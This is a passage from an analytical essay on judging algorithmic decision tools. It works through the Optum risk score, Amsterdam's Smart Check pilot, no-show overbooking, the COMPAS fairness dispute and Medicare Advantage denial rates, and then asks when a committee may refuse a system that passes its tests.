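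Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in several ways how much the choice of target mattered. They simulated a program in which equal scores meant equal illness by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the gap, since no hospital ran such a program. They trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer, which had found the same bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. A target that combined health with cost cut by 84% the excess illness among Black patients compared with white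 patients who had the same scores.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when a model predicts a stand-in for what it is meant to measure, adding inputs can improve its test results while making it worse at its actual purpose. Suppose living near a specialist clinic makes people spend more on care but has almost nothing to do with how sick they are. A model that includes distance to the clinic will predict spending better but may rank patients by need less accurately. An assessor who looked only at the accuracy of the spending predictions would recommend including distance.

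An Optum spokesperson told the science magazine Undark that the study had grossly mischaracterized the product. The company's general defense was that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This fairly describes the enrollment rules, but Obermeyer and colleagues had looked at whom the doctors actually enrolled and found that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias. A better reason for caution is that the main findings come from one algorithm at one medical center, as the researchers acknowledged and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) repeats. The manufacturer's national data reduce that worry about this product, but not about others.

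Shortly after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling the company to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. The researchers and the manufacturer treated the bias as a problem to fix. Later researchers have turned the objection into a routine check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compares possible prediction targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to find the one that produces the least bias.

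But the repair depended on agreement about the program's purpose. Predicting cost was a mistake if the program exists to help the sickest patients. A cost score might suit a hospital that wanted to enroll patients who were about to become expensive, and the finding that fewer Black patients qualified would then reflect the hospital's policy rather than an error in the score. A committee could still refuse that policy, but it could not settle whether to do so by more testing.

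### Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to settle such questions before it used a score on anyone. When residents apply for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people for investigation and to flag them more accurately. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account, based on a joint investigation by the journalism nonprofit Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper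 Trouw.

Amsterdam also hoped to avoid another scandal like the one that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. Officials using an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The city therefore chose a type of model whose scoring people can follow. It gave the model 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists a human rights assessment, a data protection assessment and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

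The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve of the plan. City employees presented it in the fall of 2021, and after two more meetings the council stopped taking part. The city had dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called using the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

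That 3% roughly fits the city's other figures. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. At that rate, about 70 of every 1,000 applicants would be investigated, and more than 35 of them would have done nothing wrong. A better screening tool could reduce the number of innocent people investigated, but only by giving all 1,000 applicants a suspicion score.

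The city itself worried most about bias. Of the many ways to measure it, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that the main harm is a needless investigation, so the same share of each group should face one. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model, converted here to counts, show how much depended on this choice.

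| First version of Smart Check, per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

About half of these applications deserved investigation, so the rates are much higher than a caseworker would see on ordinary ones. By the city's measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, since it wrongly flagged about 30% more of them. But a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be innocent, so the model was harder on the Dutch when judged by the share of its flags that were wrong. The city's measure also fails to account for how many applications in each group were clean, which the table puts at about 400 in 1,000 for non-Dutch applicants and 530 for Dutch ones. Even if the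 city had cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 137, a clean non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a clean Dutch applicant.

The gap was worse for applicants with non-Western nationalities, whom the model wrongly flagged almost twice as often as applicants with Western ones. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organizations do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

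To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western cases less weight and Western cases more. Among applications that had been fine, they did the reverse. This weakened the association between problem applications and any information that hinted at an applicant's origins. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, reweighting widened a gap for parents who cared for children full time, which the city had not tried to close. The city stated in its register that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

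Smart Check had therefore passed its designers' tests by the time the city began using it on real applicants in mid-2023. During the pilot, it scored nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

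The training data explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% in ordinary work, so the model predicted problems far too often. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have fixed this, but it has no comparable explanation for the reversal. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them completely, which would mean the city compared it with their earlier record.

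Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with that much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, although it had itself measured their bias. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, found this hard to accept. His objection has merit, because the pilot gave the city a reason not to use this model but did not show that the old procedure was fairer.

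Harry Bodaar, one of the city's welfare policy advisers, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, according to the Pulitzer Center, though he also wondered whether the time for it had simply not come yet. The city did not give up algorithms in general. Six weeks before Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the city's executive wrote in a reply to its auditors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that a ban on algorithms was undesirable and unnecessary and that human bias was at least as hard to detect. It did agree to approve high-risk algorithms itself in the future. The Participation Council had wanted the pilot ended, and the city ended it, giving bias as the reason. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was one of the reasons the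 council had opposed the pilot, and the results supported the council on that point. The pilot did not test the council's other complaint, that the project was disproportionate. If the pilot had gone well, Amsterdam would presumably have kept the model, and the council would still have opposed it.

### Double-booking patients who might not come

*Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence in a Commercial Electronic Health Record*, a 2020 Health Affairs article by Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), discusses a model that predicted missed clinic appointments and was part of UCSF's commercial electronic records system. The objection concerned what a clinic would do with the prediction. When the software marked a patient as likely not to come, a clinic could book a second patient into the same slot so that the doctor wouldn't sit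 idle.

If the first patient does come, two people share one appointment, and one or both will wait or get less of the doctor's time. Murray, Wachter and Cucina worried about which patients would be double-booked. The inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class, along with the patient's record of missed visits. Even if a clinic deleted the first three, poor patients would still get crowded appointments because of their poverty, since people miss visits when they have no car, no childcare or an employer who won't give them time off.

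Accuracy doesn't remove this objection. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and a clinic double-books 100 patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of missing the visit. Sixty of them come. If the second patients turn up 90% of the time, 54 of those 60 find someone else in their slot. They did what the clinic asked and got a worse appointment because others like them often don't come. The clinic benefits because it now usually sees somebody in the 40 slots that would have stood empty, but the burden falls on the patients who have the most trouble getting there.

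Murray, Wachter and Cucina preferred to use the same prediction to help patients attend their appointments. If a clinic phones a high-risk patient or arranges a ride and she was coming anyway, the clinic wastes a little money and she loses nothing. Using the score this way shifts the burden of a mistake from the patient to the clinic, and the model doesn't have to change.

The article argued that a harm was foreseeable but did not measure it. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), by Michele Samorani and colleagues, later did so by simulating schedules for a clinic's patients. The standard method of predictive overbooking made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. Scheduling to minimize the wait of whichever group was worse off nearly eliminated the gap, with little disadvantage to the clinic. A scheduler could therefore fix the measurable part of the objection. A person could still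 object that no clinic should give someone a worse appointment because of a forecast about her, even if the forecasts inconvenienced every race equally.

### COMPAS and the choice of test

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure before it ran the pilot, whereas the two sides in the dispute over COMPAS chose different measures after the scores had been given, and each got the result it expected. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime, using a questionnaire and their criminal records but not their race. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues for the news organization ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. Among those not charged again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants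 had received a medium or high score. Among those who were charged again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same thing regardless of a defendant's race. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were charged again. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records.

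For example, suppose there are 100 defendants in group A, of whom 50 will be re-arrested, and 100 in group B, of whom 30 will be. Two tools each label every defendant high or low risk. The middle column shows a tool whose labels mean the same thing in both groups, and the last column shows one that makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups.

| Per 100 defendants | Group B | Group A, labels mean the same as in B | Group A, error rates the same as in B |
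|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Labeled high risk | 25 | 75 | 32 |
| High-risk people who are re-arrested | 15 of 25 (60%) | 45 of 75 (60%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Low-risk people who are re-arrested | 15 of 75 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| People not re-arrested but labeled high risk | 10 of 70 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| People re-arrested but labeled low risk | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

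In the middle column the tool is calibrated, so a high-risk label means a 60% chance of re-arrest in both groups and a low-risk label means 20%. Group A has more re-arrests, 50 in total, so the tool has to label 75 people in group A high risk, compared with 25 in group B. Those 75 include 30 of the 50 people in group A who will not be re-arrested. In the last column, the tool wrongly labels the same share of people who will not be re-arrested as high risk in both groups. But "low risk" now means a 37% chance of re-arrest in group A and 20% in group B, so a judge who read the label the same way for everyone would be misled.

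A calibrated risk score can't have equal error rates for two groups unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of re-arrest. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related one soon after. In Broward County, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were charged again, so a calibrated score was bound to have unequal error rates. The theorems rule out satisfying every fairness measure at once, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports goes somewhat further than the theorems when it writes about Amsterdam that reducing one kind of bias will invariably increase another.

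Whether COMPAS passed therefore depended on whether the assessor had set "equal meaning" or "equal errors" as the formal threshold. There are decent reasons for each. A judge needs to know what a 7 means without first asking the defendant's race. But defendants who would never have reoffended could still get a 7, and in Broward their chance of getting one was nearly twice as high if they were Black. Calibration also carries over any flaws in the outcome it is measured against. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score calibrated to arrests will treat it as a difference in danger. Better data on actual offending, if anyone had it, could reduce the uncertainty about the effect of policing, but a court would still have to decide which kind of error to equalize.

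The courts did not settle the question either. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. He argued that he could not examine the company's secret formula, that the formula considered sex, and that a sentence based on how groups behave is not an individual one. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges keep using the scores, as long as they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let a score decide the sentence.

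### Which objections a better test would have met

The care-management score had a measurable defect. Optum's customers and the researchers could agree that the program was for sick people, so counting illnesses was enough to show that the score ranked them wrongly, and nobody had to give up a principle to fix it. Smart Check was also judged to have a measurable defect in the end, but only because of the reason the city gave. The pilot's figures were relevant to only one of the recipients' two complaints.

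The COMPAS dispute was closer to a pure disagreement about values, even though it was about numbers, because each side could have accepted all of the other's figures and still disagreed. Loomis's complaint about individual treatment is a purer example, as is the objection to a clinic making unreliable patients bear the consequences of their unreliability. But even the UCSF objection also involved a defect, since the model used religion and ethnicity, and a harm to Black patients that could be measured and largely removed in a later simulation.

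Pure cases are rare in the public record, and they would probably be rare there even if they were common in practice. Researchers publish when they find a gap they can measure. Officials can defend cancelling a project more easily by citing a biased result than by citing a principle, as Groot Wassink's explanation suggests. And when a committee rejects a proposal at its first meeting, nobody runs a pilot, so reporters have no results to analyze.

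Surveys suggest that such objections are common among people who are scored. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic rejection of it unchanged. If they had mainly feared uncorrected mistakes, a right of appeal should have helped more, although they may doubt that an appeal would work. Amnesty International wants governments to stop risk profiling altogether, a demand that better bias tests would not meet (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*).

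A city web page, Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, presents Smart Check as an example of involving residents and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council asked the city in writing to stop. According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city abolished the council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly. That source does not link the decision to the dispute over Smart Check. A new advisory council has replaced it, and under the rules in Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), benefit recipients or their organizations should hold at least six of its twelve seats.

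## Deciding whether an objection is about values or about a missing test

The committee member who opposes the invented plan's nursing-facility tool says that its mistakes would fall on patients who are unlikely to get them reversed. Part of this is a claim about facts, namely that the tool makes mistakes and that few patients appeal. The rest is a judgment about what a plan may do to its members. If the committee treats the whole objection as a matter of values, the vendor can fairly complain that nobody checked the facts. If it treats the whole objection as a request for data, it may spend months on measurements that would not change her mind. It does better to break the objection into parts and put three questions to each part, in this order:

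1. Could a measurement settle it? If so, the committee adds the test to the technical assessment, fixes the pass mark and has the assessors rerun it.
2. Does a law settle it? If so, the committee sends it to the plan's lawyers.
3. Would the member still object if everyone agreed on all the facts? If so, the objection is about values, and the committee has to decide it.

The chair can ask the member who objects what test result would make her withdraw the objection. This helps show whether a measurement could settle it. The chair should write down her answer before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the member can ask for another test whenever she dislikes a result, and the vendor can argue that whatever it scored was good enough. The member may still object after getting the result she named. That needn't be bad faith, since people sometimes discover what they objected to only when the number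 they were worried about turns out fine.

The answer to the legal question can change from one year to the next. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) found that insurers had refused care under clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an x-ray before more advanced imaging. CMS guidance was not detailed enough for the inspector general to determine whether this was allowed. A committee that disliked such criteria in 2019 would have had to judge them itself. Since 2024, as KFF explains, a Medicare Advantage plan's prior authorization rules may not make its coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, so a committee with the same objection would now take it to the lawyers first.

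The lawyers also need to read the CMS memo itself. GZERO Media's *Get AI out of my health care* says that insurers "cannot use artificial intelligence to deny claims", then explains that the memo forbids only denials based on an algorithm alone. A member who stopped at the quoted claim would think the law had settled her objection to the plan's tool. It hasn't, because a doctor reviews and signs each denial.

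### How many of the 120 denials were wrong

Of the invented plan's 120 denials a month, patients appeal 22, the plan reverses 21 of those, and 98 go uncontested. These numbers are scaled from the rates in a June 2026 report by HHS OIG. The 19 insurers it reviewed cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes and similar facilities. The insurers' denial rates for nursing-facility admission ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

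We can assume for now that each reversal corrected a mistake, and that the one denial the plan upheld and all 880 approvals were right. The plan then wrongly denied between 21 and 119 patients, because any number of the 98 uncontested denials could have been wrong. Its accuracy was therefore between 88.1% and 97.9%. A 95% threshold, which allows 50 mistakes, falls inside that range.

| Share of the 98 uncontested denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per month | Accuracy over 1,000 requests |
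|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 97.9% |
| 13% | 34 | 96.6% |
| 30% | 50 | 95.0% |
| 95%, as among the appealed denials | 114 | 88.6% |
| All | 119 | 88.1% |

The plan therefore meets its threshold only if fewer than about 30% of the uncontested denials were wrong, and the appeals data cannot establish whether that is true.

These figures describe the reviewers, and the tool disagrees with them on 50 requests. If the reviewers made exactly 50 mistakes and the tool disagreed with them on those 50, the tool would be perfect. If they made 119 mistakes and the tool repeated them all and added 50 of its own, it would be right 83.1% of the time. Agreement of 95% is therefore compatible with the tool being right anywhere from 83.1% to 100% of the time.

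Uncontested denials may be sounder than appealed ones if people with strong cases appeal more often. But a patient may also give up because she is confused, exhausted or alone, and such patients often have strong medical cases. Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers. KFF reports that in 2024 patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Permanente and 19.9% at CVS. Differences in the merits of the denials are unlikely to explain that whole gap.

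The 21 reversals are uncertain as well. If a reversal followed new paperwork, the reviewer may have been right to say no based on the file she had. Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's quality rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises the possibility that insurers reverse denials to avoid this. The inspector general has suggested, more charitably, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. If some of the 21 reversals followed new paperwork or were made to protect a rating, the true minimum is below 21.

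Missing documentation can be a weak reason for a denial, though. In a 2022 study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, physicians found that insurers had rejected some requests for lack of documentation even though the records already in the file were enough to support them.

That study is the best available guide to what an audit would find. The inspector general took a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The reviewers estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's count, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials that year, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those. The overturn rate was therefore far higher than the estimated error rate for all denials. But appeals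 reversed only about 6% of all denials, so if 13% is right for the year, roughly half of the wrong denials stood.

The invented plan shouldn't simply adopt the 13% rate, because it covers all kinds of care. The rate for nursing facilities may be higher, since stays in post-acute facilities were one of three prominent types of service among the wrong denials. The plan also reversed 21 denials, and 13% of 120 is only about 16. Either denials of nursing-facility care are wrong more often than average, or some of the reversals weren't corrections.

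To find out, the plan could draw 100 uncontested denials at random from the past few months and ask outside physicians to judge each one against Medicare's rules, using only the records that the reviewer had. If they found 13 wrong denials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 21%, below the 30% mark. If they found 28, it would run from about 20% to 37%, which includes 30%, so the plan would need a larger sample. The plan has no reason to wait for the inspector general's own review of a sample of case files on post-acute care. That review is planned, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a statement from LeadingAge, a trade association whose members include nursing homes.

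The committee has to decide what the physicians should count as a mistake. If the physicians see only the original file, they measure how well the reviewers did their job. If they also see records that arrived later, they measure how many patients needed the care and didn't get it. A plan could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and the committee member is probably more worried about patients missing care they needed.

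Suppose the audit finds 13 wrong denials in 100 by either measure, and everyone accepts the result. The plan passes its threshold with about 34 wrong denials a month. Of the patients affected, 21 get their care after an appeal and about 13 never get it. If the member says this is tolerable, her objection was about a missing test. If she says a plan shouldn't adopt a procedure that leaves 13 people a month without care they are owed, mostly because they didn't know how to fight the denial, she has a values objection, and a second audit would be a waste of money.

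### The "90% error rate"

The best-known number in the dispute over these tools has the same weakness. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients and families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that the company knows its model "has a 90% error rate". They base this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that insurers or federal judges reverse more than 90% of denials on appeal. Lawyers use that phrase for claims their clients believe but cannot yet prove. The figure covers only appealed denials, as Potter pointed out when it recirculated as breaking news in September 2026.

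The invented plan's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The plan reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed. Wrong denials make up between 17.5% and 99% of all its denials, and between 2.1% and 11.9% of all its decisions. Someone who hears "90% error rate" will probably picture a tool that gets nine patients in ten wrong. A system that approves 880 of every 1,000 requests could be wrong that often only if most of its approvals were wrong too.

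The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023) is the source of that figure, but it covers a different market, the individual insurance sold on HealthCare.gov. Customers there appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denied claims, and insurers upheld 59% of the denials they reconsidered. Only about 2% of the denials were on grounds of medical necessity. At a 0.2% appeal rate, the invented plan would hear one appeal every four months instead of 22 a month. The complaint combines this rate with a reversal rate from another market, where patients usually win their appeals. The inspector general's 18% appeal rate isn't a perfect substitute, because it covers requests for admission, and several of the plaintiffs are contesting decisions to end a stay.

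The plaintiffs also weaken their 90% figure by alleging that UnitedHealth usually declines to contest cases that reach an administrative law judge, so that no case reaches a court. If that is true, the reversals at that level reflect the company's legal tactics and are not evidence that the original denials were wrong. The plaintiffs' own appeals don't fit the figure well either. Independent reviewers turned down appeals by Glennette Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Chester Perry, although Kell had won an earlier one. These losses are weak evidence against the figure, because patients who win their appeals have less reason to sue.

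It also isn't clear that the 90% has anything to do with nH Predict. The tool estimates things like how many days a patient will stay, so its errors would be in days, whereas an appeal reverses a medical director's decision. If reviewers followed the estimates closely, as the plaintiffs allege, the reversals would be evidence against the tool, but whether they did is in dispute.

The inspector general's newer data may support the plaintiffs less than they appear to. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, barely more than the 95% for all the insurers together. LeadingAge takes the 97% to mean that an algorithm gets decisions wrong that often, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's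 coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year before those decisions. If so, the 97% describes how naviHealth's staff judged admissions.

Overturn rates depend heavily on which appeals and insurers are counted. KFF found that insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials for all services in 2024. For 2025, it found a rate of 67%, using figures from six of the largest insurers and leaving out urgent requests.

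The inspector general concluded more carefully from the 95% that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, which is a good reason to order the audit. Patients also wait while they appeal, and a high overturn rate is enough to identify that harm without an audit. LeadingAge reports that a decision took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, usually with the patient still in a hospital bed. At the invented plan, 22 appeals a month would mean about 130 days of waiting.

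### What a mistake costs

Counting a tool's mistakes in an audit doesn't settle how sure the plan should be before it refuses care. Suppose a new version of the tool gives, for each request, a perfectly calibrated probability that the stay is unnecessary under Medicare's rules. A doctor would still have to consider each patient, and the plan would still have to choose the probability above which the tool recommends a denial.

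Call that probability *p*. If the plan approves the request, there is a chance *p* that it pays for a stay the patient didn't need. The expected cost is *p* × C(wrong approval). If the plan denies the request, there is a chance 1 − *p* that it refuses a stay she did need, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(wrong denial). Denying costs less when

*p* > C(wrong denial) / [C(wrong denial) + C(wrong approval)]

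For the cost of a wrong approval, the plan can use $16,000, which KFF reports is the average amount traditional Medicare paid for a nursing-facility stay in 2023. The cost of a wrong denial has no agreed figure, so the two used here are illustrative. If the plan counts only $1,000 for handling an appeal, the cut-off is 1,000 / 17,000, or about 6%. If it counts $50,000 for the harm to the patient, the cut-off is 50,000 / 66,000, or about 76%.

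Suppose a patient's stay has a 40% chance of being unnecessary. With the low cost for a wrongful denial, denying her has an expected cost of $600 and approving her $6,400, so the tool recommends denial even though she probably needs the care. With the high cost, the expected cost of denying her rises to $30,000, so the tool recommends approval.

The table applies both cut-offs to an invented month in which the tool estimates a 3% chance of not needing the stay for 700 patients, 40% for 180 and 80% for 120.

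| Per 1,000 requests | Cut-off 6% | Cut-off 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 300 | 120 |
| Denied but needed the stay | 132 | 24 |
| Approved but did not need the stay | 21 | 93 |

Both columns come from the same model, with the same probabilities, calibration and score on any test of how well it ranks patients. The plan decides whether to approve the 180 patients in the middle group by choosing a cost. Approving them means paying about $1.15 million for 72 unnecessary stays to avoid 108 wrong denials, or roughly $10,700 for each wrong denial avoided. A committee should debate whether avoiding a wrong denial is worth that amount, because technical staff can't settle the question by improving the model's test scores.

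An ordinary accuracy target also includes a judgment about how bad each mistake is. It treats wasting the plan's money and sending a patient home too early as equally bad, so the rule gives a cut-off of 50%. Hardly anyone would defend that choice if asked, but a plan makes it whenever it picks the system with the highest accuracy.

The plan could measure some of what goes into the cost of a wrong denial, such as how often patients it turned away fell, returned to the hospital or paid for the care themselves. Gene Lokken's family allegedly paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month for about a year, a total of roughly three times the illustrative $50,000, although a lead plaintiff is not a typical patient. But the plan cannot settle by measurement whether to count a family's expenses as heavily as its own, or at all.

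A plan that counts only its own expenses will also deny more readily when fewer members appeal, because it spends the $1,000 for handling an appeal only if someone files one. With 18% of patients appealing, the average is $180 per denial, and the cut-off falls from 6% to about 1%. The committee member's worry about patients who don't appeal therefore applies to the cut-off as well as to the mistakes.

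### Whether the vendor can leave the costs out

Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that this risk requires scientists to make value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, an assessor who declares a denial tool "accurate enough" has already judged how much a wrong denial matters.

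Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that. A scientist couldn't choose one right standard of evidence anyway, because different people will use the same result for different purposes. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the claim that the probability has a certain value. Jeffrey thought that having a degree of confidence in something was different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence.

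Jeffrey's reply is good practical advice for the invented plan. The vendor's original tool recommends approval or denial, so the vendor has already picked a cut-off, and the committee may never learn what it was. CVS's developers made such a choice visible when they tested one setting to maximize savings and another to maximize automatic approvals. If the vendor supplies calibrated probabilities instead, the committee can set the cut-off itself and record why.

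It doesn't remove all the value judgments from the model, however. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the risk of error before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and decide what their evidence is. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were borderline and required a judgment. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer will call more of them tumors, and the final probability will be higher.

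A reviewer with a sparse file on a patient with a broken hip has to make a similar call. If she treats missing notes as proof that the stay is unnecessary, the file enters the training data with that label, and the model learns her caution about spending as if it were a medical fact. The model can be perfectly calibrated to such labels, but a 76% cut-off would then protect patients less than the committee thinks, since some people with high scores would have needed the care. The problem is partly a missing test, because the plan can ask physicians to relabel a sample of old cases. But the physicians will meet borderline files too, and someone has to tell them whether to label care as necessary when the evidence is unclear.

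Jeffrey's division of labor also doesn't help a committee that must vote before the facts are in. Whether patients do as well at home as in a facility is a factual question, and the plan could answer it by following the people it denied for a year. But if the vendor's contract is up for signature next month, the committee has to decide while the member's factual objection is still unresolved. Waiting costs the plan money if the tool is harmless, and going ahead deprives patients of their recovery if it is not. The committee has to treat that choice as a question of values, even though a year later it would have been a question for the assessors.

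## Grounds on which a passing system can be refused

After this sorting, a committee may be left with an objection that no test or law will settle. It still needs a reason for refusing that an opponent could examine and dispute, because the vendor has met every requirement set for it and deserves to know what else is wrong.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness in machine learning, covers the kind of question the committee is answering, which is whether an organization is morally justified in automating a decision at all. They call this the question of legitimacy and want it answered before anyone compares error rates between groups. Making facial recognition equally accurate for every race, for instance, does not help people who fear that a government will use it to oppress them.

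In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because they had high COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in those scores. Narayanan leaves the question open, but anyone who answers no has an objection that a bias test can't resolve.

### Discomfort is not a ground

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) separates two meanings of legitimacy, whether the public believes someone is entitled to a power and whether they really are. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because software looks objective, companies keep it secret, and people stop questioning what they deal with every day.

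If a tool's legitimacy doesn't depend on public approval, a hostile newspaper story can't make it illegitimate. A committee that refuses a tool because it would look bad would, by the same logic, have to approve it if the committee were sure nobody would find out. Bad publicity costs money, but management can weigh that without a value committee.

A member's unease is still useful, because she may have noticed something she can't yet name. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that public pressure has pushed companies to change, as in the campaigns against sweatshops. The committee can ask her what would have to be different for the feeling to go away. She doesn't yet have a case unless her answer leads to one of six grounds that a committee could defend in public.

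### Gains from other people's losses

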